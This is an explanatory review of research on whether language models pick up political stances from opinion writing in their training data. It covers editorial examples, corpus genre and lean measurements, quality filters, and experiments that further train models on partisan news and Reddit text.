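# Do language models absorb stances as well as facts from opinion writing?

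## What would it mean for a model to absorb a stance?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to write by predicting an enormous collection of text, called its corpus, one word at a time. Much of a typical corpus is written to inform, including encyclopedia entries, manuals and court records. Some of it is opinion writing, which is text written to evaluate or persuade, such as editorials, reviews, opinion blogs and advocacy.

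Models pick up facts from opinion writing, but it is less clear whether they also absorb its stances. For example, a model trained on many attacks on rent control might argue against it when a user only asks what it is. One model may answer millions of people, so even a slight bias would reach many of them. But "absorbing a stance" can mean several things, and people who disagree about whether models do it are sometimes disagreeing about what the phrase means.

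### One editorial, taken apart

The Los Angeles Times' *Yes on Prop. 21* (2020) is an editorial asking Californians to vote for a ballot measure that would have let cities expand rent control. Parts of it are checkable facts. A 1995 state law, the Costa-Hawkins Act, bars cities from applying rent control to apartments built after that year. A 2019 law, which expires in 2030, caps most annual rent increases at 5% plus inflation. Other parts are evaluations, such as calling rent control "a helpful tool" and its extension to some single-family houses "a reasonable response" to investors buying them up. A few phrases mainly show who is writing. "We would discourage cities from enacting vacancy control" (keeping the cap in place after a tenant moves out) could hardly come from a tenants' union or a landlord, but sounds like an editorial board that supports rent control and is wary of taking it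 too far.

Some sentences are hard to classify as either fact or evaluation. The editors wrote that, according to research, moderate rent stabilization limits displacement without discouraging construction. A reader can check that claim, but the editors also chose to cite it. The Press Democrat's *No on 21*, an editorial on the same measure from another California newspaper, describes the same law in much the same terms but recommends the opposite vote. Its editors instead cited a Stanford study of San Francisco, where 15% of rental units left the market after rent control came in, and a 1992 poll in which 93% of American Economic Association members agreed that rent ceilings reduce the quality and quantity of housing. Even if every figure in both editorials is right, someone who read only one would come away with a slanted view. How far anyone can separate facts from evaluations is itself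 a hard question.

The two newspapers differ in stance, which is a position for or against something, or a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of it, as expressed in text. The definition doesn't depend on what anyone privately feels, so it applies to a model's output as well as a columnist's. A lean is a consistent direction in a model's or a corpus's stances across many political questions, so a single editorial supporting rent control expresses a stance but is not evidence of a lean.

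Text on the same subject can also carry no stance. When a later measure, Proposition 33, proposed repealing Costa-Hawkins outright, the California Secretary of State published a plain description of what the change would do and how it would likely affect renters and landlords. The Secretary of State also published campaign arguments, including one that called the measure a "deeply flawed scheme". Official summaries, campaign arguments and editorials are different genres, which are kinds of text defined by their purpose and situation. (Corpus linguists call them registers.) A text's genre is a good guide to how much stance to expect, and sometimes to which stance.

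### Attitudes in word counts

Before today's chatbots existed, researchers had found that statistics learned from text reflect human evaluations. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers computed from the words that tend to appear near it. Their embeddings came from about 840 billion words of web text. For each flower name, they took its average closeness to pleasant words such as "love" and "peace" and subtracted its average closeness to unpleasant words such as "filth" and "poison". They then did the same for insects. Flowers scored as more pleasant than insects, with an effect size of 1.50. A psychological test that times how quickly people pair such words had given an effect size of 1.35, though the two numbers aren't directly comparable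 because they measure different things. The same method also reproduced racial prejudice, with European-American names closer to the pleasant words than African-American names were.

The vectors also held facts. Caliskan and colleagues compared how strongly 50 occupation words were associated with women to the actual share of women in those jobs in the United States, and found a correlation of 0.90. A procedure that only counted neighbouring words had picked up both labour statistics and the view that flowers are pleasant, without marking one as fact and the other as attitude. Later work, including *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018), tried to identify which parts of the training text were responsible for such associations.

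Such an embedding gives each word a single vector, no matter how many people used the word or why. An earlier draft of the study, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), likens its measurement to an average over everyone who wrote the corpus, with no way to observe how those writers differed. This is a serious limit for a subject like rent control, where averaging the two newspapers' views produces an opinion that neither holds.

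### Why predicting words rewards learning attitudes

A language model can make different predictions for each newspaper because its predictions depend on everything earlier in the text. The model is a probability distribution over the next word given the preceding ones, p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), although the units are actually tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the first and largest training stage, the training software adjusts the model to make the word that actually came next more probable. The penalty at each step is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that word.

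A model picks up attitudes because they help it predict text, even though the training procedure doesn't refer to them. Suppose half the editorials in a corpus favour rent control and half oppose it. Supporters complete the phrase "rent control is" with "helpful" nine times in ten and with "harmful" once, and opponents do the reverse. A model that ignores the author can do no better than give each word a probability of one half, for an average loss of 1 bit per occurrence. A model that uses the earlier paragraphs to identify the author's side can reduce this to about 0.47 bits. Training favours such reductions wherever they occur in the corpus.

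Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested this on a toy encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each a list of ten statements by a single author. A third of the authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed another, and a third accepted everything in both sets, contradictions included. Andreas trained a small neural network to predict the articles, which had no author labels. A linear classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state partway through an article with 98% accuracy. When he set the network's starting state to the average for the first type of author, 89% of the statements it produced were ones that type believed. Although neither the encyclopedia as a whole nor the network had a coherent viewpoint, the network could be made to write from one.

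Andreas points out that real authors are more than lists of propositions, and the evidence from real text is patchier. Several groups have improved prediction by giving a model information about the author. *Large Human Language Models* (2023) cites a 2019 system that supplied this information as a learned vector and cut perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, by 10 points on New York Times and academic text. Stance is a harder case. In *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context*, Soni, Kunjadiya and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to classify tweets using the author's older tweets as context. In one example, a tweet about family planning and foreign aid did not make its author's view of atheism clear, but the author's older complaints about religious groups did. Across the whole stance test, however, including the author's history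 did not improve the score (69.1 with it and 71.4 without, not a statistically significant difference). Few of the tweets came with any history, so this is weak evidence either way.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Companies then turn the base model into an assistant using example answers and preference judgments, in later stages called post-training. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) describes this sequence in terms of personas. A persona is the kind of speaker whose knowledge, tone and attitudes are consistent with the model's text. On this view, pretraining supplies many personas, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant.

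### Knowing a view, voicing it, and voicing it unasked

If this is roughly right, any decent base model has learned attitudes in some sense. Whether it has absorbed them depends on which of three outcomes we mean by "absorbed."

In the weakest sense, a model absorbs a stance by learning that some people hold it. The evidence for this is that the model can accurately describe economists' objections to rent control, or correctly label an unfamiliar editorial as hostile. A historian of propaganda knows many views in this sense without agreeing with them.

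A model may also be able to voice the view. A researcher can test this by asking for one side and checking whether the text takes it. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) did this for 212 political issues, combining each with a thousand templates drawn from real users' requests for writing such as essays, blog posts and poems. GPT-4o-mini wrote consistently positive text on 167 of the issues when the prompt framed them positively, and consistently negative text on 197 when the prompt framed them negatively. Two of the smaller models took the requested side on only about 58% of issues. Models also decline to take some positions, and *POW* (2025) identifies these for 27 models by having each write short essays on a series of political propositions.

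The third outcome is that the model expresses the view by default, meaning when the prompt does not ask for any particular viewpoint or speaker. One answer is weak evidence of a default, since a model's output varies from run to run and with the wording. Röttger and colleagues therefore counted a model as having a clear default on an issue only when at least half its responses to the neutral framing had the same stance. Each of the eight models they tested, all current in late 2024, had a clear default on more than 70% of issues. These defaults include consistently neutral stances. Of GPT-4o-mini's 180 clear defaults, 69 were neutral and 111 were for or against something.

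A model may be able to voice a view that it rarely voices by default. *LLM Persona Unlearning* notes that a trait may score low under an assistant's ordinary instructions and high once the instructions ask for it. But the ability and the default aren't fully independent. In Röttger and colleagues' data, the more uniformly positive GPT-4o-mini was about an issue by default, the less often it produced wholly negative text on request (a correlation of −0.65).

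Even a firm default doesn't show that opinion writing caused it. Röttger and colleagues say their results cannot establish the cause. Models might favour same-sex marriage, for instance, because their makers trained them to encourage fairness and kindness. To show that a model absorbed a stance from text, an experimenter would want to further train two copies of the same model on texts that give the same facts but take different stances, then compare the copies' answers to neutral prompts. The California editorials wouldn't work as training texts because they give different facts. A model whose answers shifted against rent control after training on The Press Democrat's editorial might only have learned about the 15% of San Francisco's rental units.

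### A formula for the default

Some arithmetic helps to show how a model can learn every attitude in its corpus and display hardly any of them. Treat the model's response to a prompt as a draw from one of several genres, each with its own mix of stances:

P(stance | prompt) = Σ₍g₎ P(g | prompt) × P(stance | g)

The sum is over genres g. The first factor is the weight on each genre given the prompt, and the second is how often text in that genre expresses the stance.

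Now take an open-ended prompt about rent control and some invented figures. Editorials have a weight of 0.5 and are 80% against and 20% for. Advocacy has 0.3 and is 10% against, 90% for. Encyclopedia text has 0.2 and takes no stance. The chance of a response against rent control is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.43, and the chance of one in favour is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.37. The remaining 0.20 is neutral. Next, leave the stances within each genre alone and change only the weights, to 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9:

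| What the model does with the prompt | Against | For | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 43% | 37% | 20% |
| Weights 0.05, 0.05, 0.9 | 4.5% | 5.5% | 90% |
| First weights, but editorials now 20% against and 80% for | 13% | 67% | 20% |

With the new weights, the model looks almost neutral, with a slight lean in favor. But it still has everything it learned. A prompt that asks for a newspaper editorial pushes the editorial weight close to 1, and the output is again about 80% against. Post-training or a more formal wording of the question could change a default in this way.

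The bottom row shows the other route, in which the weights stay the same and the editorials change, as they might after further training on a newspaper that supports rent control. Someone who sees only that the default has moved would have to ask for each genre separately to tell which of the two happened.

The formula is simplified so that a prompt affects stance only through the choice of genre, but a prompt about a landlord's bankruptcy would surely shift the stance within editorials too. Real genres also overlap. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) give a more general version for base models. It replaces the sum over genres with an integral over authors' states (their emotions, beliefs and goals), and the context still matters after the author is fixed. They also argue that post-training does more than reweight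 the mixture. An assistant's personality becomes largely independent of the context, and the model is no longer a simple mixture of human speakers. The middle row of the table is therefore an idealized picture of an assistant, but it does show that a model can contain strong opinions and still be neutral by default.

### Two ways to measure stance

Most studies of political lean have used a forced-choice test, a questionnaire that makes the model agree or disagree with set statements. The most common is the Political Compass Test, which uses 62 statements to place the respondent on an economic and a social axis. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test as efficient and consistent enough for millions of responses, but acknowledges that it misses open-ended reasoning. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) raises the further concern that models may tend to agree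 with whatever statement they receive.

In an open completion test, the model continues a text or answers a question freely, and a person or a second model judges the stance of what it wrote. Röttger and colleagues used a scale from 1 (only favourable points) through 3 (neutral or ambivalent) to 5 (only unfavourable points), with a separate label for refusals. Their judge model often confused "only" with "mostly" but almost never mistook a favourable text for an unfavourable one. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) uses a slightly altered version of their instructions to the judge.

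The two kinds of test can give different results for the same model. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that models gave substantively different answers to the Political Compass statements when they weren't forced to choose, and different answers again in open-ended writing. Some newer studies use both formats. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), for example, asks a model five direct questions about each politician's post and also has it reply to the post and comment on it. For measuring a model's defaults, open completion is closer to what users see. Base models are awkward to test in either format because they continue text and have not been trained to answer questions.

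## How much opinion writing is in training data, and does its lean match the models'?

Few companies publish their training data, so most of what researchers know about it comes from open corpora, built largely from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. These corpora can hold trillions of tokens, far too many for people to read. To estimate how much of the text is opinion writing and which way it leans, researchers have language models label it and check samples of the labels by hand.

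### Counting opinion writing

*Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the more detailed counts of text by genre. It covers the English pages of HPLT v2, a public web corpus that comes with genre labels from an automatic classifier. The Opinion label, which covers reviews, opinion blogs and religious sermons, had about 416 billion tokens, roughly the length of 400 million newspaper editorials. News had 404 billion, Informational Persuasion (advertisements and commercial sites) 421 billion, and Description (text that describes a thing or a person) 781 billion.

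The nine main labels add up to about 2.85 trillion tokens, which would make Opinion 15% of the total. This share is rough because a page can have several labels or none. Description is supposed to be a subdivision of Informational Description, yet it has more tokens than the 695 billion counted for that broader label. The categories are also poorly suited to political questions. A sermon, a restaurant review and a column on rent control all count as Opinion, and an advocacy group's fundraising page could easily be labeled Persuasion.

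### Why developers keep it

Myntti and colleagues tested what each genre contributes to a model's abilities. They trained a separate small model (1.71 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network) on the text under each genre label, using 100 billion tokens for each model and repeating text where a label had too little. They gave every model the same nine multiple-choice tests of reasoning and knowledge.

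| Training text | Tokens available (billions) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Pages labelled both How-to and Informational Description | 70 | 46.5% |
| Random sample of the whole corpus | – | 45.7% |
| Description | 781 | 45.2% |
| How-to instructions | 100 | 44.7% |
| Opinion | 416 | 44.7% |
| Narrative (news and blogs) | 545 | 44.1% |
| Informational Description | 695 | 43.7% |
| Discussion forums | 314 | 43.1% |
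| Interviews and speeches | 32 | 42.2% |
| News only | 404 | 41.8% |
| Persuasion | 421 | 39.3% |
| Machine-translated text | 306 | 37.4% |
| Lyrics and poems | 20 | 35.8% |

Myntti and colleagues rank Opinion fourth of the twelve labels, practically tied with How-to. They were surprised by Opinion's rank and by how badly News did. The Opinion model was strongest on commonsense questions, reasoning about social situations and working out whom a pronoun refers to. Perhaps this is because reviewers and columnists so often explain why people do things, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

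Mixtures did better than single genres. A mixture of How-to, Description and pages labelled both How-to and Informational Description scored 46.6%, the same as a model trained on FineWeb, a widely used filtered corpus. Adding an equal share of Opinion raised the score to 47.5%, the best in the study. Adding Narrative as well lowered it slightly to 47.2%, and adding forums lowered it to 46.4%.

So a developer who threw out opinion writing to keep a model neutral might end up with a less capable model. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because Myntti and colleagues trained one model per mixture and a gain of 0.9 points could partly be luck. Their models were also tiny by current standards. More importantly, all nine tests measure skills rather than attitudes, so the study gives a reason to keep opinion writing in corpora but doesn't show what attitudes models absorb from it.

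### What quality filters let through

Before training a model on web text, developers usually score each page with a quality filter, a small program that estimates how useful the page will be, and discard pages that score low. Most of these filters are not designed to remove slanted text, but they can change how much opinion writing ends up in a corpus and whose opinions it contains.

An early example is the filter OpenAI used for GPT-3, released in 2020. OpenAI trained the filter to distinguish random web pages from Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter and examined a public replica of the Reddit-linked pages. The BBC and The Guardian each supplied about 1.5% of the documents in the replica, more than any other site, followed by The Washington Post and The New York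 Times. Just 1% of the sites supplied 75% of the documents.

They then ran the filter on 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers. Schools in wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas got higher scores, and so did schools in counties that leaned Democratic. The political link is a raw correlation and may only reflect that such counties tend to be urban and educated. The individual effects were also modest. A doubling of local home values went with a rise of one percentage point in the average score.

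Subject matter made a much bigger difference. Among 10,000 student opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Scores did not differ detectably between articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets, so a filter like this would keep a polished political column even if its facts were wrong.

Newer filters work differently but also increase the share of political text. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl text into 24 topics and, separately, into 24 formats such as tutorials, academic writing and comment sections, then examined how two filters changed the mix. FineWeb-Edu predicts how educational a language model would rate a page, and DCLM-fasttext selects pages that resemble a reference collection made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations. Both filters raised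 the share of pages about politics, health, science and history, as well as the share of knowledge articles, tutorials, academic writing and question-and-answer forums. DCLM-fasttext kept many more comment sections than FineWeb-Edu did.

Much of what developers call quality is a choice of genres and subjects. Wettig and colleagues copied the FineWeb-Edu filter's mix of topics and formats but picked pages at random within each combination. This recovered 84% of the filter's average improvement on benchmarks, though the same method recovered only 35% for DCLM-fasttext. They also found that a page's topic and format are nearly independent. Cutting back on political pages would therefore leave plenty of opinion writing on other subjects, and plenty of political writing would remain if developers cut back on a particular format instead.

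### Which way the text leans

Genre counts can't show whether the opinions in a corpus lean left or right. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, tried to measure this for the corpora behind three families of open models, OLMo, Falcon and Pythia. They drew random samples, typically of about 200,000 documents per corpus. In the latest version of the paper, two language models (Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B) label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. If only one model labels a document neutral, it counts as partisan, and if the two labels are on opposite sides, Gemma's is used.

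An average of 5.4% of documents in the four pretraining corpora leaned left or right. There were between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The post-training data had less political text, about 2.5% of documents, but a higher ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents. For OLMo 3, that ratio was 4.47 to 1 in the preference judgments and 6.29 to 1 in the example answers.

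An earlier version of the paper, which used a different classifier and the data for OLMo 2, gave ratios from 2.3 to about 12. The direction of the imbalance was the same across versions, but its size depends on which corpora and classifier the researchers use.

The classifiers make many mistakes, some of which raise the measured ratio and some of which lower it. Ceron and colleagues tested them on American news articles that experts had rated for slant. Each classifier on its own missed about half of the left-leaning articles, usually by calling them neutral, but only about 30% of the right-leaning ones. This difference would make the true imbalance larger than the measured one.

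The classifiers also wrongly assigned a side to about one in ten neutral articles. Because around 95% of a web corpus is neutral, even a much lower error rate could distort the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents. If the classifiers labelled 3,600 of 100,000 documents left-leaning and 1,800 right-leaning, the ratio would be 2 to 1. But if they had mislabelled just 1% of the neutral documents as left-leaning, about 950 of the 3,600 would be errors and the real ratio would be closer to 1.5 to 1. The error rate on ordinary web pages must be well below one in ten, since most pages have nothing to do with politics, but the paper doesn't measure it. Its second test set, made from web documents, left out neutral ones.

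As a further check, Ceron and colleagues counted documents from 94 news outlets whose slant they already knew. Left-leaning outlets supplied 86% of the matching documents in RefinedWeb, Falcon's corpus, and 85% and 80% in OLMo 3's two pretraining corpora. This estimate still depends partly on the classifier, though they call it classifier-free, because they counted only documents the classifier had already labelled left or right. The list of outlets was also lopsided, with 74 on the left and 20 on the right.

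The sources of the text help explain the imbalance. In the corpora for OLMo 2, The Guardian and HuffPost supplied more left-leaning documents than any other news outlets, while right-leaning documents came more often from blogs and online communities such as FreeRepublic. In the main corpus, established news outlets supplied 11% of the left-leaning documents and 7% of the right-leaning ones. Late in pretraining, the Allen Institute for AI, the non-profit that trained OLMo 2, used a second, more strictly filtered corpus, in which those shares were 14% and 1%. One would expect this if filters favour edited, formal prose and the right publishes less of it on the open web. But the overall ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents rose only slightly, from about 2.8 to about 3.1.

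### Matching the text to the models

Ceron and colleagues next compared the text with what the models say. For each of eight policy issues, they had a language model decide whether each left- or right-leaning document supported the policy, opposed it or did neither. (The two classifiers they considered for this job had an average precision of 0.77 and 0.78, meaning that a bit more than three-quarters of their labels were correct.) If S documents support a policy and O oppose it, the stance score is

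(S − O) / (S + O)

The score runs from −1, where every document with a stance opposes the policy, to +1, where every one supports it. In a sample of Dolma, OLMo's main pretraining corpus, 1,513 documents supported stronger environmental protection and 376 opposed it. The score is therefore (1,513 − 376) / (1,513 + 376), or 0.60. Their counts for Dolma give these scores for all eight issues:

| Policy | Support | Oppose | Score | Usual left position |
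|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection | 1,513 | 376 | 0.60 | Support |
| Liberal society (civil rights, gender equality) | 4,219 | 1,137 | 0.58 | Support |
| Larger welfare state | 1,427 | 438 | 0.53 | Support |
| Open foreign policy (trade, alliances) | 859 | 534 | 0.23 | Support |
| Law and order | 1,310 | 1,774 | −0.15 | Oppose |
| Restrictive migration policy | 413 | 588 | −0.17 | Oppose |
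| Free-market economic policy | 681 | 2,134 | −0.52 | Oppose |
| Spending cuts | 363 | 1,289 | −0.56 | Oppose |

Ceron and colleagues scored the models' answers on the same issues and calculated the correlation between each model's eight scores and those of its corpus. The average over seven pairs of models and datasets was 0.88, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The base version of OLMo 3 had a correlation of 0.92 with Dolma, and the version trained on example answers had one of 0.96 with those answers. Falcon's correlation was 0.88. Pythia's was 0.66 and not statistically significant, which they attribute to the number of unusable answers it gave.

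OLMo 3's base model already took the same sides as the finished assistant, but more weakly. Ceron and colleagues conclude that the match between data and model is mostly in place by the end of pretraining. *It's the humans, not the data*, a 2026 paper on geopolitical questions, reaches the opposite conclusion and is one of several studies that trace a model's bias to post-training.

### What a correlation of 0.88 is worth

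Because the comparison covers only eight issues, the 95% confidence interval for OLMo 3's base model and Dolma is wide, from 0.62 to 0.99. The true relationship could be anything from moderate to nearly perfect.

The wording of the issues also limits what the correlation can show. The left usually supports the policy on four of the issues and usually opposes it on the other four. A crude model that scored +0.5 on the first four and −0.5 on the rest would have a correlation of 0.93 with the Dolma scores in the table, about the same as the real model's. A high correlation therefore shows that the model and corpus both lean left, but it shows very little about whether a model's stance is stronger on the issues where its corpus is more one-sided, as one would expect if it learned its stances from the text issue by issue.

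Most of the corpora and most of the models had their weakest stance on law and order, which hints at a closer match, but this is only one issue out of eight.

The comparison also covers little variety in corpora or models. The four pretraining corpora have an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so Falcon's answers would probably match OLMo's corpus nearly as well as its own. Five of the seven pairs involve versions of a single model, OLMo 3. None of the large public corpora in the study leans right. The comparison would be more convincing if it included one that did and checked whether the model trained on it also leaned right.

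Ceron and colleagues state that their correlations don't establish causation. Public opinion could instead shape both the corpus and the model. Suppose most people favour environmental protection, including most of those who write web pages or example answers for assistants. Web text and assistants would then both lean that way, even if the assistants had learned nothing from the attitudes in that text.

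### Training data or public opinion?

If public opinion explained the match, models should agree with opinion surveys about as well as they agree with their corpora. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, using 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and gun control. An existing survey had asked at least 1,500 Americans about each case. Xu and colleagues asked eight models the same two-option questions, 30 times per case with varied wording. They also searched five public corpora for documents about each case and had Meta's Llama 3 70B rate each document's support for the Court's decision from 1 to 5.

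Corpora and public opinion can differ widely. In *Baze v. Rees*, the Court allowed executions by lethal injection, and 79% of the people surveyed agreed. The 927 documents on the case from Dolma had an average rating of 2.25, which is on the opposing side of the scale.

The two OLMo models were the only ones in the study whose exact pretraining corpus, Dolma, was available. Their answers correlated with Dolma at 0.57 and 0.63, but not significantly with the answers of the public, Democrats or Republicans. This is better evidence than the eight-issue comparison because it covers four times as many questions, and because a model that gave the liberal answer every time should have matched the Democrats.

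The results for other models are harder to interpret. Llama 3 70B had a correlation of 0.53 with RedPajama, an approximation of its training data, and 0.48 with Democratic respondents, a difference that was not statistically significant. T0, an older model, was significantly correlated only with the general public. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, was not significantly correlated with the English corpora that Xu and colleagues used as stand-ins for its training data.

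GPT-4o's result is the hardest to interpret because OpenAI has not disclosed the model's training data. Its answers matched Dolma and two other public corpora significantly better than they matched any of the human groups. The three corpora closely resemble one another, and GPT-4o's training data may well resemble them too. If so, the result fits the idea that models take on the lean of web text in general, but a good match with a particular corpus is weak evidence that the model's lean came from that corpus.

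The survey comparison doesn't fully rule out a common cause either. The people who write most web text and the people who decide how an assistant should answer may share opinions that the wider American public doesn't. Models would then match web text better than surveys without having absorbed anything from it. This is possible because all eight models had been through post-training. Xu and colleagues looked for a link between OLMo's answers and its post-training data and found none, but their evidence was limited because only 15 of the 32 cases appeared in the example answers and only 10 in the preference data.

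Measurement is another weak point. Llama 3 70B's ratings correlated at 0.68 with a human's, which is decent but leaves room for systematic error. Llama was also one of the eight models tested. If a language model tends to rate ambiguous documents as closer to its own stances than they are, its ratings will make a corpus's lean look more like the model's, and perhaps more like other models' too.

Researchers disagree on how the same kind of text leans. *From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) used language models with different personas to label text on 15 political topics in C4, another large web corpus. It found a strong progressive lean on gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion, but a fairly even balance on economic topics. In Ceron and colleagues' Dolma sample, however, documents opposing free-market policy outnumbered those supporting it by three to one. Real differences between the corpora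 may explain some of this gap, but some probably comes from the methods, since Ceron and colleagues only counted stances in documents already classified as left or right.

Simple counts can also fail to predict what a model does. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) compared how models rank news outlets with how often public corpora mention each outlet in a document that also contains the phrase "journalistic standards". The rankings did not match the counts. This is a fairly weak counterexample, because a document might mention an outlet's standards to attack them, and because the models' training data was not public. Still, it is a reason not to assume that what is common in a corpus will be prominent in a model.

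Researchers can avoid most of these problems by changing the training text and seeing whether the model's answers change. In one such experiment, in *From Data to Model in Bias*, further training on C4 text gave some evidence that a corpus's lean can carry over into a model's answers. *State media control influences large language models*, from New York University's CSMaP research centre, reports the same kind of experiment with government-scripted news.

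## Does further training on partisan news and forums shift a model's politics?

Most researchers can't afford to pretrain large models from scratch repeatedly, so experiments that change the training text usually rely on further pretraining. An experimenter makes several copies of an existing model and trains each one further on a different corpus, using the same procedure. If the copy trained on left-leaning text ends up clearly to the left of the copy trained on right-leaning text, the text is the likely cause. Public opinion and the preferences of the original model's developers can't explain the gap, because they are the same for both copies.

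Further training on partisan text is a much stronger test than a correlation between corpora and models, but it doesn't show which features of the text made the difference. Left- and right-leaning corpora differ in their subjects, vocabulary and the facts they report, as well as in stance.

### Six corpora and a questionnaire

*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment of this kind, which used two models from 2019, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. GPT-2 continues text, as today's models do. RoBERTa learned by filling in hidden words in a passage, so it can't hold a conversation.

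They assembled six corpora of about the same size, three from news outlets and three from Reddit. Each set had a left, a centre and a right corpus. The centre Reddit corpus came from forums that weren't about politics. To avoid creating hateful models, they removed text that a classifier flagged as hate speech.

The researchers measured the models' politics with the Political Compass Test, whose two scores run from −10 (left or liberal) to 10 (right or conservative). For RoBERTa, they followed each statement with the sentence "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probability of words like "agree" and "endorse" with that of words like "disagree" and "oppose". GPT-2 wrote ten responses to each statement, and another model judged whether each response agreed with the statement.

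Further training generally moved the models toward the political leaning of the corpus. The largest shift was in RoBERTa's social score, which went from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit text. Most shifts were far smaller. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and its economic score by 0.90, while news changed them by 0.64 and 0.61. The 1.60-point average seems inconsistent with the largest shift, since a 6.00-point change from one of the three Reddit corpora would alone make the average size at least 2.00. It may be a net figure in which shifts in opposite directions partly cancel.

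A shift of 0.61 points on a 20-point scale could change which side of the centre a model appears to be on, because the 14 existing models that Feng and colleagues tested were, on average, only 0.87 points from the centre on economics.

Feng and colleagues also split each corpus at 20 January 2017, the day of Donald Trump's first inauguration, and trained separate copies of the models on the earlier and later text. In most cases the later text left the model further from the centre, as one would expect if American politics had become more polarized. Among the exceptions, RoBERTa came out further left on economics after training on the later right-leaning Reddit posts than on the earlier ones, and GPT-2 did something similar with right-leaning news. The researchers suggest that the models had picked up anti-establishment views about the economy on the right, but shifts this small could also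 be noise.

Finally, the researchers tried to create an extreme model by training RoBERTa on more partisan text, with more passes through it. Its economic score stayed near the centre, and its social score moved somewhat but remained far from either end of the scale (−10 and 10). They call this finding preliminary and warn that someone else might succeed.

### From the questionnaire to other tasks

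A shift on a questionnaire might not affect anything else a model does. To check, Feng and colleagues took four of the partisan versions of RoBERTa and trained them all on the same labelled examples of hate speech and misinformation. They then tested how well each version detected new examples (all scores are percentages):

| Further pretraining | Hate speech against Black people | Against LGBTQ+ people | Against white people | Against men | Misinformation, all sources |
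|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 89.93 | 90.19 | 86.22 | 85.63 | 88.61 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 89.84 | 89.96 | 85.13 | 86.20 | 87.84 |
| Right-leaning news | 88.81 | 88.91 | 86.35 | 86.93 | 86.51 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.03 | 88.43 | 86.86 | 83.69 | 86.01 |

The versions trained on left-leaning text were slightly better at spotting hate speech against Black and LGBTQ+ people, and those trained on right-leaning text were slightly better at spotting it against white people. The results for men don't fit the pattern, since the two right-leaning versions had the best and the worst scores. Most of the gaps are one or two points.

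The original RoBERTa scored 88.80 at detecting misinformation, slightly higher than all four partisan versions. The left-leaning versions were more likely to flag false claims from right-leaning media and less likely to flag those from outlets such as CNN and The New York Times, while the right-leaning versions did the opposite. For example, neither right-leaning version flagged Trump's 2016 claim that crime was reaching record levels. Neither left-leaning version flagged a statement by Bernie Sanders about water prices in Flint, Michigan, that the dataset marks as false.

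So the effect of the partisan text lasted through another round of training and appeared in a task that didn't ask for an opinion. But the model could have learned the claim about crime as a fact rather than absorbed an attitude, because right-leaning outlets may have repeated the claim more often and rebutted it less.

Feng and colleagues also combined the partisan versions into an ensemble, which scored 90.88 on misinformation detection, compared with 88.61 for the best single version. On two hate-speech datasets, the ensemble scored 90.21 and 91.84, compared with 88.78 and 90.19. They attribute the gains to the range of perspectives. But ensembles often beat single models even when their members have no political differences, so a fairer comparison would be with an ensemble of versions that all had the same lean.

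### Small shifts and mixed genres

Almost any narrow training can change a model's political answers. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one model to prefer coastal American sports teams and another to prefer Southern ones, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both models' political answers differed greatly from the original model's, but were usually similar to each other and had no clear lean.

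This makes it risky to read a small move away from the original model as an absorbed stance. Part of the average shift of 0.64 points after training on news might be disturbance of this sort. Left-leaning text generally moved models left and right-leaning text moved them right, which is harder to explain this way. But that pattern comes from two old, small models and a forced-choice test, and critics of such tests doubt that they predict what models write freely.

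The bigger problem for the question of opinion writing is how the news corpora were put together. The articles came from a dataset that Liu, Zhang and colleagues described in *POLITICS* (2022). They gathered 3.7 million political articles from 11 American outlets and labelled each outlet left, centre or right. They removed videos, duplicates and articles that weren't about US politics, but their cleaning steps don't separate opinion pieces from reports. A plain Fox News report of a Senate vote therefore counts as right-leaning text, and a conservative's guest column in The New York Times counts as left-leaning.

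As a result, it is unclear whether the reports or the editorials shifted the models' politics. Training on Reddit shifted RoBERTa more than training on news did, and forum posts are presumably more opinionated than news articles. But they also differ in style and subject, so this is only weak evidence that opinion writing has the larger effect.

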